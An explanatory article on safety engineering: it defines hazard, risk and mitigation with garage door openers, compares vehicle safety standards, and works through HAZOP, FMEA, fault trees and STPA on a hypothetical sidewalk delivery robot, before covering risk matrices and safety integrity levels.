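# Safety engineering: finding hazards, reducing risk, and why a clean test record does not show that a system is safe

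## What do engineers mean by hazard, risk and safety?

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that tries to keep machines and other technical systems from hurting people or doing serious damage. Before an accident happens, safety engineers ask how a design could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and change the design until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Much of the discipline developed around missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Engineers now also apply it to cars, medical devices and, with more difficulty, software that learns its behaviour from data.

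Safety engineers identify hazards and mitigate the expected risk from them, as Philip Koopman explained in the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of self-driving cars, said that a team that drives around to see what happens is not doing safety engineering. Some people who build dangerous machines instead run the system, repair whatever goes wrong, and call it safe once nothing more goes wrong. Koopman later criticized that approach at a trade conference on 23 June 2026, in remarks about machine learning that controls physical things such as driverless taxis and household robots. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports him saying that there is a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" and that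 many people in AI do not understand what safety assurance involves.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* calls testing the key to reducing coding errors in safety-critical systems, and says most of it should take place in the real world. Because that claim is about coding errors and Koopman's is about hazards, how far the two claims conflict depends on what "error" and "hazard" mean.

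### The terms, applied to a garage door

An electric garage door opener is a simple example for explaining hazard, risk and safety. A motor raises or lowers a heavy door when someone presses a button. Between 1982 and June 1989, such doors trapped and killed 43 American children who were trying to get out of the garage as the door came down, according to *43 Children Die* (1990), a warning from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

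A *loss* is an outcome that engineers set out to prevent. In this case, the losses are the death of a child and the brain damage that other children suffered. A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to a loss in unfavourable circumstances. The hazard here is a closing door that does not back off when it touches something. Often the door will touch an object such as a bicycle, and nobody will be hurt. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* describes a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident.

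Engineers focus on hazards because accidents also depend on conditions that designers can't control. Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who has worked on safety for some forty years, illustrates this with a chemical plant in *Safety III* (2020). People die when the plant releases a toxic chemical, the weather carries it towards them and they are in its path. The plant's designer controls only the release, so the designer has to prevent it. Similarly, the maker of a garage door can't control where a four-year-old stands, but does decide what the door will do on contact.

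*Risk* combines the probability of a loss with its severity. *Expected risk* multiplies the two for each hazard and adds up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability that a given hazard leads to a loss in a set period, such as a year of use, and s is the severity of that loss on a common scale. Garage doors have more than one hazard. CPSC's *Non-Reversing Automatic Garage Door Openers Are a Hazard* warns that a badly unbalanced door can crash to the floor by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a door that fails to reverse kills someone once in ten million years of use, that a crashing door breaks someone's arm once in a hundred thousand years, and that the designers give a death a severity of 100 and a broken arm a severity of 1. Each hazard then contributes 0.00001 to the total (0.0000001 × 100 for the first and 0.00001 × 1 for the second), so a designer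 who looked only at deaths would miss half of it.

The sum covers only the hazards that somebody has identified, so an unlisted hazard adds nothing to the figure but goes on hurting people. Garage doors are again an example. More than a decade after federal rules on closing doors came in, CPSC's *Garage Door Operators/Gate Operators* (2004) described several recent incidents in which children had become trapped under partly open doors, and the agency's staff were working to have the standard changed.

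*Mitigation* is a change to the design, the operation or the surroundings that lowers the risk from a hazard. Garage door openers made for the American market since January 1991 have had to reverse on contact, and since 1993 they have also needed a second protection, such as an electric eye a few inches above the floor that reverses the door when something crosses its path. CPSC also tells owners to test the door every month and to mount the wall switch out of children's reach. The risk that remains after mitigation is the *residual risk*. CPSC knew of 46 deaths from March 1982 to December 1990 and 62 by November 1996, or about five a year before the rule and fewer than three a year after it. The rule may not explain the whole drop, because the count had already reached 43 by June 1989, so deaths seem to have slowed before the rule took effect, and a voluntary standard had been improving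 new openers since 1982.

The remaining terms all refer to the *specification*, the written requirements that say what a system must do. American law specifies that the door must reverse within two seconds of touching a two-inch-high block on the floor. An opener that does this is *correct* in that respect, because correct means only that it meets the specification. A *failure* occurs when the system, or a part of it, stops doing what the specification requires, as when a worn switch no longer registers the block. A *bug* is a fault in software, measured against the specification. A control program that waited three seconds before reversing the door would have one. *Reliability* is the probability that the system performs as specified for a given time under given conditions, such as the probability that the opener works through ten winters without a failure.

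All of this is relative to a document, and the document may specify the wrong thing. *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), a study in the journal *Pediatrics*, tested 50 openers and found that 88% reversed when the door came down on a block of wood, but only 40% did when it came down on a child-sized resuscitation mannequin lying on its back. An inspector who tested only with a block would have found nothing wrong with many of the openers that failed with the mannequin. The researchers advised owners to test with a large roll of paper towels, which gave results much closer to the mannequin's.

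In the Embedded interview *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, Koopman says that getting rid of all the bugs does not mean that anyone has thought of all the hazards. The garage doors are an example. They also show that a realistic test can expose a bad requirement as well as a bad part. But somebody first has to think of using the mannequin, and that is hazard analysis, even if they don't call it that.

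### Two standards for cars

Carmakers use a more formal vocabulary. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and that definition rests on a chain of others, which Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out:

- Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context, according to "valid societal moral concepts".
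- Risk combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm.
- Severity is an estimate of how much harm one or more people could suffer in a hazardous event.
- A hazardous event is a hazard together with an operational situation, meaning a scenario that can occur during the vehicle's life.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent.
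- Harm is physical injury or damage to persons.

If a car's electronics sometimes brake hard for no reason, the unwanted braking is the hazard. It does little harm in an empty car park, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind, it creates a hazardous event of high severity, and the engineers have to reduce the risk until it is no longer unreasonable.

The most important restriction in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is that it covers only hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It excludes fire, electric shock and similar hazards unless such a malfunction directly causes them. Some old garage door openers stopped the door on contact but did not reverse it. Such a door, resting on a child, was doing what its designers intended, so it would not be a hazard under the car standard's definition. Koopman and Widen identify the underlying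 assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. However, the design intent is meant to include measures that reduce risk, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken.

A second gap is in how the industry applies the standard. Carmakers tend to assess hazards one at a time and deem the vehicle safe if no single hazard leaves an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to assess the risk of the vehicle as a whole, so a car with two hundred hazards could be deemed safe if the risk from each was just below the limit.

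UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a vehicle as safe if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable for the entire item, as defined in its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It highly recommends adding up the risks. It also uses loss instead of harm, which includes injury or death of people or animals and damage to property or the environment. A driverless car that regularly scraped parked cars but never injured anyone would cause a good deal of loss under UL 4600, though no harm under ISO 26262.

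The wider definition also has a weakness, because it lets the people who write the safety case decide what "safe" means. Koopman helped create UL 4600, so he is not a neutral judge between the two standards. In slides from June 2025, he went further than the wider definition, extending loss to include "negative societal externalities" and risk to include patterns of losses. One reason is that a driverless taxi may stop to avoid a crash and block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis had got in its way. Nobody could definitively show that any of them had injured someone, but delaying a fire engine is still a safety problem.

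Leveson objects to including acceptability in the definition of safety because it leaves open who decides what is acceptable, the company that profits from the machine or the person it may injure. She suggests that few people would call their bank account secure if thieves got into it only twice a month. She prefers the absolute definition in MIL-STD-882, the American military's standard for system safety, which defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No aircraft or car meets this definition, and Leveson grants that nothing is absolutely safe, but engineers can measure how close they come to it. An authority that has to decide whether an aircraft may fly still needs a threshold, and engineering alone cannot supply one under either definition. In daily work the dispute probably changes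 little, because both sides begin with the hazards and have to accept some residual risk.

### Where system safety came from

The absolute definition reflects its origins. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, in accidents that killed 8,547 people. Investigators blamed the pilots for most of the accidents. Many aeronautical engineers disagreed, and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft as they built in performance and structural strength. Ballistic missiles strengthened their case, because a missile has no pilot to blame. The Air Force developed its Atlas and Titan missiles in a great hurry. It built the launch sites and trained the crews while still testing the missiles, and many problems in how the parts worked together went unnoticed until it was too late. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four blew up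 in their silos during tests. The Air Force had planned to keep the system for at least ten years. Leveson writes that it gave the system up after less than two, mainly because of safety deficiencies.

Until then, engineers had usually followed a "fly-fix-fly" approach. They investigated a crash, removed its cause, wrote the remedy into the standards and flew again. This reduced repeat accidents but could not prevent the first accident of each kind, which was unacceptable when a nuclear warhead was on board. Rebuilding finished weapons was also extremely expensive. In 1966 the Department of Defense required a system safety programme in every development or modification contract, and the first edition of MIL-STD-882 followed in 1969. Its successor, *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), named the early identification of hazards, and their elimination or control, as the principal contribution of system safety.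 Leveson considers fly-fix-fly legitimate only when the science behind a new technology is still missing, because experiment is then the only way to learn, as it was in early aviation. She adds that such experiments now rely on test pilots and wind tunnels and do not endanger the public.

This leaves someone building a driverless car today with two questions. How do engineers find hazards and reduce risk before anyone is hurt? And why can't a team conclude that its car is safe when it has tested for years and no longer sees any bugs?

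## How are hazards found before anyone is hurt?

Engineers look for hazards through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the states that a system must not get into and the ways it could get there. Leveson, in *An STPA Primer* (2013), describes it as "investigating an accident before it happens". Because there is no wreckage or witness to examine, the analyst has to work from the design and assume something about how accidents come about. Leveson argues that every method of analysis has such an assumption built into it. An analyst whose method assumes that accidents begin with broken parts will mostly find hazards of that kind.

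Three older methods (HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees) and one newer one (STPA) are easiest to compare on a single machine.

### A delivery robot and its hazards

A hypothetical delivery robot, the size of a suitcase, carries groceries along the pavement at walking pace and uses pedestrian crossings. A camera reads the pedestrian signal, a radar looks for approaching vehicles, and a navigation computer decides when to set off. A mobile connection links the robot to a remote operator, who watches several robots and can take over. If the connection drops for more than two seconds, the robot stops and waits for it to come back. The designers wrote that rule because they did not want the robot to drive unsupervised.

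The analysis starts from losses. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, advise analysts to list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each answer into a loss. For the robot that includes drivers and pedestrians who never ordered any groceries. The list might be:

- L1: Someone dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: Vehicles, buildings or other people's property suffer damage.
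- L3: The company loses the robot or its cargo.

The hazards are the states of the robot that can lead to these losses:

- H1: The robot is in the path of an approaching vehicle (L1, L2, L3).
- H2: The robot is moving towards a person or a structure with too little room to stop (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: The robot blocks the way of someone who cannot get round it (L1).
- H4: The robot gives off flames or toxic smoke (L1, L2, L3).

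The wording follows rules from the handbook. A hazard should describe the whole system, not a component, so H4 does not mention the battery. If it did, the team might never ask what else could burn. A hazard should not use the word "unsafe", because it has to specify what is unsafe. It also has to be a state that engineers want to prevent altogether. "The robot is on the road" does not qualify, because the robot has to cross the road to make deliveries on the other side. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards once the list grows beyond about seven to ten, because reviewers have more trouble spotting gaps in a long list.

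The Carnegie Mellon chapter *Safety* recommends starting with accident reports on similar systems, and several already exist for delivery robots. On 26 October 2026 a Starship Technologies robot entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. This is an example of H1. Because the injuries happened inside the bus, a team that had defined its loss as "the robot runs into someone" would have had no reason to consider the bus passengers.

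News reports also describe cases of H2 and H3. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* reports that two robots from different companies smashed the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within 48 hours in March 2026. Landymore's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* mentions a robot that suddenly reversed into a woman and threw her to the ground, and another that kept cutting off a man on a mobility scooter and braking in front of him. None of these reports involves a fire, but H4 stays on the list because the robot carries a battery.

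### HAZOP: what if the robot departs from the plan?

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, was first used in chemical plants in the 1970s. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the procedure in *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Specialists from several disciplines go through a design part by part under a trained leader, preferably with a recorder taking notes. For each part, they write down the *design intent*, which is what the designers want the part to do. They then combine features of the part with *guide words*, short prompts such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to produce deviations from the intent. In a chemical plant, "flow" combined with "reverse" means liquid running backwards through a pipe. The team asks what could cause each deviation and what could result from it.

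For the robot, one part of the design is the act of crossing. The design intent might read: "When the pedestrian signal shows walk, the robot drives straight across and reaches the far kerb before traffic starts to move." A pass with seven guide words could give this worksheet:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow | Action to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot does not set off | A parked van hides the signal | It blocks the kerb ramp (H3) | Wait beside the ramp |
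| Early | It sets off before the walk signal | The software takes another light for the signal | H1 | Also check that traffic has stopped |
| Late | It sets off near the end of the walk phase | Pedestrians crowd the kerb | H1 when traffic starts | Check the time left before setting off |
| Less | It drives more slowly than planned | Snow or wet leaves | H1 when traffic starts | Measure the grip before the kerb |
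| Part of | It crosses only part of the road | A wheel jams | H1 | Find a way to get it off the road |
| Reverse | It drives backwards | The software plans a way round an obstacle | It hits someone behind it (H2) | Look behind before reversing |
| Other than | It crosses something other than the planned street | The map is out of date | It drives onto a railway line (H1) | Check the map against the camera |

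The "early" row describes what happened in Tallinn. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. A robot in Philadelphia also entered a crossing against the signal, and a truck hit it, according to FOX 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia*. Filling in this row is easy after such an incident, but a team working beforehand has to think of the advertisement on its own. The guide words help only by making the team ask about every kind of deviation in turn.

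A HAZOP team starts from the design intent and traces each deviation from it back to its causes and forward to its consequences. The team records the deviations and recommended actions in a worksheet. The designers work out most of the remedies afterwards, as this is not the main purpose of the meeting.

The worksheets get long even for a single task. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, applied the method to a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. He described the task with nine conditions, such as "the patient is sitting down" and "the robot is in front of the patient". Applying six guide words to each condition gave 54 possible deviations. For example, applying "no" to "the robot is in front of the patient" describes a patient who tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and who may fall. Guiochet found that analysts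 sometimes interpret the same guide word differently, which he thought harmless as long as somebody finds the hazard. He was more concerned that the result depends heavily on who does the analysis and what they choose to examine.

### FMEA: what if this part breaks?

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst takes each part, lists the ways it can fail, and reasons forward to the consequences. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) distinguishes three levels of effect: the *local effect* on the part itself, the effect at the *next higher level*, and the *end effect* on the whole system. It also puts each failure in one of four severity categories, from catastrophic (I) to minor (IV). A few rows for the robot might look like this:

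| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | Next higher level | End effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel motor | Seizes | The wheel stops turning | The robot cannot move | It stands in the path of a vehicle (H1) | I |
| Signal camera | Image freezes on "walk" | The computer receives an old picture | The robot sets off on red | H1 | I |
| Battery cell | Short-circuits | The cell overheats | Neighbouring cells catch fire | H4 | I |
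| Radio modem | Stops transmitting | No data reaches the operator | The robot stops and waits | Late delivery | IV |

The result is a list of failures in order of severity. If the analyst also has figures for how often each part fails, they can rank the failures by severity and probability together, which is called criticality analysis. The worksheet also shows *single failure points*, parts whose failure alone stops the system because no spare part or emergency procedure makes up for it. If the robot cannot roll with one wheel locked, each wheel motor is a single failure point.

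A failure much like the one in the wheel-motor row happened in Miami on 15 January 2026, when a Coco Robotics robot stalled on a railway track and a train crushed it. The man who filmed the collision said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes and a delivery driver had already alerted the company. In the Straits Times article *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*, Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure". The company also said that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. In an FMEA, such monitoring would count as a *compensating provision*, an action by an operator that cancels or reduces the effect of a failure. Monitoring did not get this robot off the track in time, so an analyst should ask how long a rescue takes before giving any credit for one.

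FMEA works best on hardware whose failure modes engineers know. The 1980 standard states that it "does not apply to software". Engineers can extend the method to software by treating a wrong output as a broken part. The chapter *Safety* recommends asking of every machine-learned model how its predictions could be wrong and what hazard could follow. The Department of Defense conceded that probably the greatest criticism of FMEA was that it had done little to improve designs, chiefly because analysts worked too late and in isolation from the designers.

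### Fault trees: what would it take for this to happen?

In fault tree analysis, the analyst picks one undesired event, the *top event*, and reasons backwards to its causes, then to the causes of those causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 under an Air Force contract for the Minuteman missile (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). At the time, parts failed often, and engineers had no way to analyse all the combinations of failures that could launch a missile by accident.

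Gates connect the events. An *OR gate* means that any one of the events below it is enough. An *AND gate* means that all of them have to occur. With H1 as the top event, a small tree for the robot looks like this:

- The robot is in the path of an approaching vehicle. OR gate:
  - A: A wheel motor seizes halfway across the road.
  - The robot drives out in front of a vehicle. AND gate:
    - B: The radar fails to detect the vehicle.
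    - The robot sets off at the wrong moment. OR gate:
      - C: The camera image freezes on "walk".
      - D: The operator sends the command to cross by mistake.

A *cut set* is a combination of the lettered events that is enough to cause the top event. It is *minimal* if it no longer suffices once any of its events is taken away. Writing "+" for OR and "·" for AND, the tree T becomes an expression that the analyst can multiply out:

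T = A + B·(C + D) = A + B·C + B·D

The minimal cut sets are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The combination {B, C, D} would also put the robot in front of a vehicle, but it is not minimal, because B and C are enough without D. The set {A} has only one member, so nothing else in the design protects against a seized motor. The radar appears in both of the other sets, so a better radar would make both less likely.

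An analyst who knows how likely the basic events are can estimate the probability of the top event. If the events are rare and independent of each other, it is roughly the sum over the minimal cut sets:

P(T) ≈ P(A) + P(B)·P(C) + P(B)·P(D)

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the total, so engineers can direct their spending to those events. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. If the camera and the radar share a power supply, one dip in voltage could freeze the image and disable the radar, and P(B)·P(C) would be far too low. NASA gives the example of a cut set of identical valves, which can all fail together because of one manufacturing defect.

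A tree also contains only what its author thought of. NASA warns that it covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic, not everything that could go wrong. Thomas gives the example of a tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that included the computer displaying no alert, but left out the air traffic controller not noticing an alert that did appear. He adds that the method has no rule for when to stop asking about causes. Analysts often stop where the causes get complicated, so software may end up as a single box labelled "software failure" with nothing underneath.

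### The robot that stops as designed

Suppose the robot is halfway across a four-lane road, on a walk signal, when a lorry pulls up between it and the nearest phone mast. The connection drops, and two seconds later the robot stops, as its specification requires. The operator sees a frozen picture and cannot send a command. The signal then changes, and the traffic starts to move while the robot is still in the road.

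To a driver, this robot looks just like one with a seized motor, but every part of it is working, including the modem. A gap in mobile coverage is an ordinary event, and although the designers foresaw it and wrote a rule for it, the fault tree above has no branch for it.

The FMEA comes closer to finding the hazard because it has a row for a modem that stops transmitting. That row lists the effect as "late delivery" and gives it the mildest severity category, because whoever filled it in assumed that stopping was the safe response. The Department of Defense defines severity by the worst potential consequence, so a careful analyst would have asked where the robot might be when it stopped. Even then, the obvious remedy would be a better modem, which would not address the danger from the lorry.

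HAZOP's results depend on which part of the design the team examines. If the team examines the crossing, the guide word "part of" leads them to consider a robot that stops halfway, and someone who remembers the two-second rule may list it as a cause. If they examine the rule itself, the design intent is that the robot stops when the connection drops. The guide words then lead them to consider a robot that fails to stop, stops late, or stops when the connection is fine. A robot that stops promptly in the middle of the road after losing its connection is behaving as intended, so the team has no deviation to record.

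An analyst can include this kind of hazard using any of the older methods. NASA, for example, allows human errors, software errors and any other relevant event in a fault tree. An analyst could add "the connection drops while the robot is on the road" beside the seized motor, where it would form a minimal cut set on its own. But an analyst who is looking for broken parts has no prompt to add it. Leveson calls accidents of this kind *component interaction accidents*, as opposed to *component failure accidents*. Here, the interaction is between a patchy network, a cautious rule and the robot's location.

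### STPA: which commands could be unsafe?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst starts with losses and hazards, identifies the commands that could cause a hazard, and then asks why a person or machine might give those commands. The method produces constraints on how each part of the system must behave. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

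**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** The list for the robot already exists. Negating each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. H1 becomes "The robot must not be in the path of an approaching vehicle." A second constraint applies if the first is violated: "If the robot is in the path of a vehicle, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision." Neither constraint specifies a solution, because a better one may still be found at this stage.

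**Step 2: draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and information coming back up. For the robot it has three controllers above the motors and wheels:

| Controller | Commands going down | Information coming back |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Permitted streets, robots per operator, procedures | Incident reports, delivery times |
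| Remote operator | Cross, stop, take over the steering | Video, position and battery level |
| Navigation computer | Cross the street, stop, steer | Signal image, radar data, wheel speed |

Each controller has a *control algorithm*, the rules it uses to choose commands, and a *process model*, its information about the state of what it controls. A human operator's process model is usually called a mental model, and their control algorithm may be a written procedure.

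Drawing the structure can reveal a flaw before the main analysis begins. The operator's video and commands both travel over the mobile connection. When the connection drops, the robot stops, and the operator, the only person who could move it out of the road, loses contact with it.

**Step 3: identify the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard in four ways. Here they are for "cross the street", which the navigation computer sends continuously to the motors from one kerb to the other:

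| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The computer does not command the crossing while the robot waits on a ramp that a wheelchair user needs | H3 |
| Provided | The computer commands the crossing when a vehicle will get there before the robot is clear | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer commands the crossing too late in the walk phase for the robot to reach the far kerb | H1 |
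| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops commanding the crossing before the robot has left the road | H1 |

The last kind also includes a command that lasts too long. If this happens, the robot drives past the far kerb and into the people waiting there (H2).

Every entry must include the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "The computer stops the robot" is not enough, because stopping is usually harmless. The circumstances must be the actual ones, not those the controller has on record. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work. Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories of entry are provably complete, but a team can still overlook an entry that belongs in one of them.

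**Step 4** is to find the loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a sound command could have no effect. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has failed, because its rules are flawed, because another controller sent it an unsafe command, or because its process model is wrong. The handbook illustrates a wrong process model with an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is operating, the wheel speed signal can briefly read zero. The brake computer then registers the aircraft as stationary and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

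The last row of the robot's table leads to this scenario:

> The robot is crossing a four-lane road on a walk signal. A lorry blocks the mobile connection for more than two seconds. The navigation computer correctly detects the loss and stops commanding the robot to cross, because its rule for a lost connection is the same wherever the robot is. The operator cannot see or move the robot. The signal changes, and the robot is in the path of approaching vehicles (H1).

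The fault is in the rules the designers specified, which the computer followed perfectly. Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing a scenario with a list of single factors, such as "connection lost", because that reduces the analysis to an FMEA. The danger here comes from several facts being true at once, most of them harmless on their own. Many beginners find this step hard to structure, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way for them to write scenarios.

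The safety constraint comes from turning the unsafe control action round: "The navigation computer must not stop commanding the crossing before the robot has left the road." As it stands, this is too crude. If a cyclist swerves in front of the robot, it should certainly stop. A better version would be:

> If the connection drops while the robot is on the road, the navigation computer must take the robot to the nearest kerb it can reach without entering the path of a vehicle or a person, and stop it there.

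This also implies a condition for setting off. The robot must not start a crossing that it could not finish without the operator.

The team then has to check the new rule against the table as well. The robot will now drive a few metres with nobody watching, which the old rule was meant to prevent, and it may stop on a kerb ramp (H3). Testers can also use the constraint to design a specific test, in which they cut the connection at every metre of a crossing and see where the robot stops. Few people would think of this test if they regarded stopping as safe.

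### Choosing and combining the methods

Leveson claims that STPA finds all the causes that the older methods find, as well as others. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives a similar reason for applying STPA to a medical robot, which is that many modern safety problems arise between components that work correctly. The stopped robot only illustrates how STPA can find additional causes, since it is an invented accident of the kind that STPA was designed to catch. Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, so their claims alone are not enough to establish how much more it finds in practice.

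For H4, an FMEA that goes through the battery cell by cell is a more natural way to find out whether one bad cell can set fire to its neighbours. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. A team building the robot would therefore do well to use both methods. It can also alternate between reasoning forward from a failure to a hazard and backward from that hazard to its other causes, as the chapter *Safety* suggests. None of this guarantees a complete list of hazards. Guiochet says this of his own method, and adds that no single technique can find every hazard.

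Some methods can also be used earlier than others. An FMEA of the hardware needs a list of parts, and a HAZOP study needs a fairly detailed design. STPA can start with little more than one controller, one command and something to control. Starting early matters because, according to a 1984 estimate that the *STPA Handbook* cites, engineers make 70% to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety while a system is still a concept. The decision to make the robot depend on a remote operator is one of them. Correcting the two-second rule in a draft specification means rewriting a sentence. But a robot that has to find the kerb on its own may need another sensor, which is much easier to add before anyone has built the body.

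## How is a risk measured and brought down?

Once a team has listed the hazards, it needs to estimate the risk from each one to decide which to tackle first. It also needs a target to compare those estimates with, so that it knows when to stop.

Take hazard H1 from the delivery robot's list, in which the robot is in the path of an approaching vehicle. All the figures for the robot are invented. A company runs 2,000 robots, which together make 6 million crossings a year. One crossing in 100,000 puts a robot in a vehicle's path, and one in 50 of those events causes a serious injury, perhaps to a driver who swerves or a bus passenger who falls. The expected number of serious injuries is:

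6,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/50 = 1.2 a year

The company's target is 0.01 serious injuries a year, or one in a century. It has to reduce the risk by a factor of 120.

### Risk matrices

Teams rarely have such figures early in a project, so many of them sort hazards into broad categories instead. A *risk matrix* is a table that turns a category of severity and a category of probability into a rating. This one comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an edition of MIL-STD-882 that the department amended in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*:

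| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident kills someone, disables someone totally and permanently, or costs at least $10 million. A critical one causes permanent partial disability, puts at least three people in hospital, or costs at least $1 million. A marginal one makes someone miss at least a day's work or costs at least $100,000. The probability level "eliminated" is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level.

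Someone with the proper authority has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. If the risk is rated serious or high, a representative of the users has to agree as well.

Suppose a typical serious injury from H1 leaves someone partly disabled for life, which makes it critical. The standard describes each probability level both for a single item and for a whole fleet. A single robot would cause such an injury about once in 1,700 years, which fits the remote level ("unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item") and gives a medium rating. The fleet would cause more than one a year, which fits the occasional level ("will occur several times") and gives a serious rating. Two careful analysts with the same figures could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the users' representative has to agree. The department prefers numerical data to these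 descriptions where representative data exist.

### Safety integrity levels

While a risk matrix rates a hazard, a *safety integrity level* (SIL) specifies how dependable a protection against the hazard has to be. The protection is called a *safety function*, such as holding the robot at the kerb when a vehicle is coming. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The car industry later adapted the standard into ISO 26262.

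Some safety functions only have to act occasionally. An airbag's control unit runs whenever the car is on, but most airbags never have to inflate. If a function has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the standard limits its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed (up to once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often or continuous) |
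|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At SIL 3, a function in continuous use may have at most one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years.

The required level depends on how far the risk without the protection exceeds the target. With 60 dangerous events a year among 2,000 robots, each robot needs the protection about once in 33 years, so the column for occasional use applies. If a single safety function had to reduce the risk by the full factor of 120, it could fail at most once in 120 events, a probability of about 0.008, which corresponds to SIL 2.

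For each safety integrity level, IEC 61508 requires redundancy and a sound development process as well as a low failure probability, because the probabilities mainly describe hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, but a bug is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. According to the Department of Defense, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data".

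The department therefore rates software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. The robot's navigation software can send it into the road before anyone has time to intervene, so it falls into the highest of five control categories. Because the severity is also rated critical, the team must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. The department warns that this rating determines how much work the team must do and is not an assessment of risk.

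### How carmakers rate hazards

Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* (up to S3) is how badly the event could hurt someone. *Exposure* (up to E4) is how often, or what share of the time, the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* (up to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

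Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that the scales are logarithmic, so adding the ranks approximates multiplying the quantities they represent. The sum determines the *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

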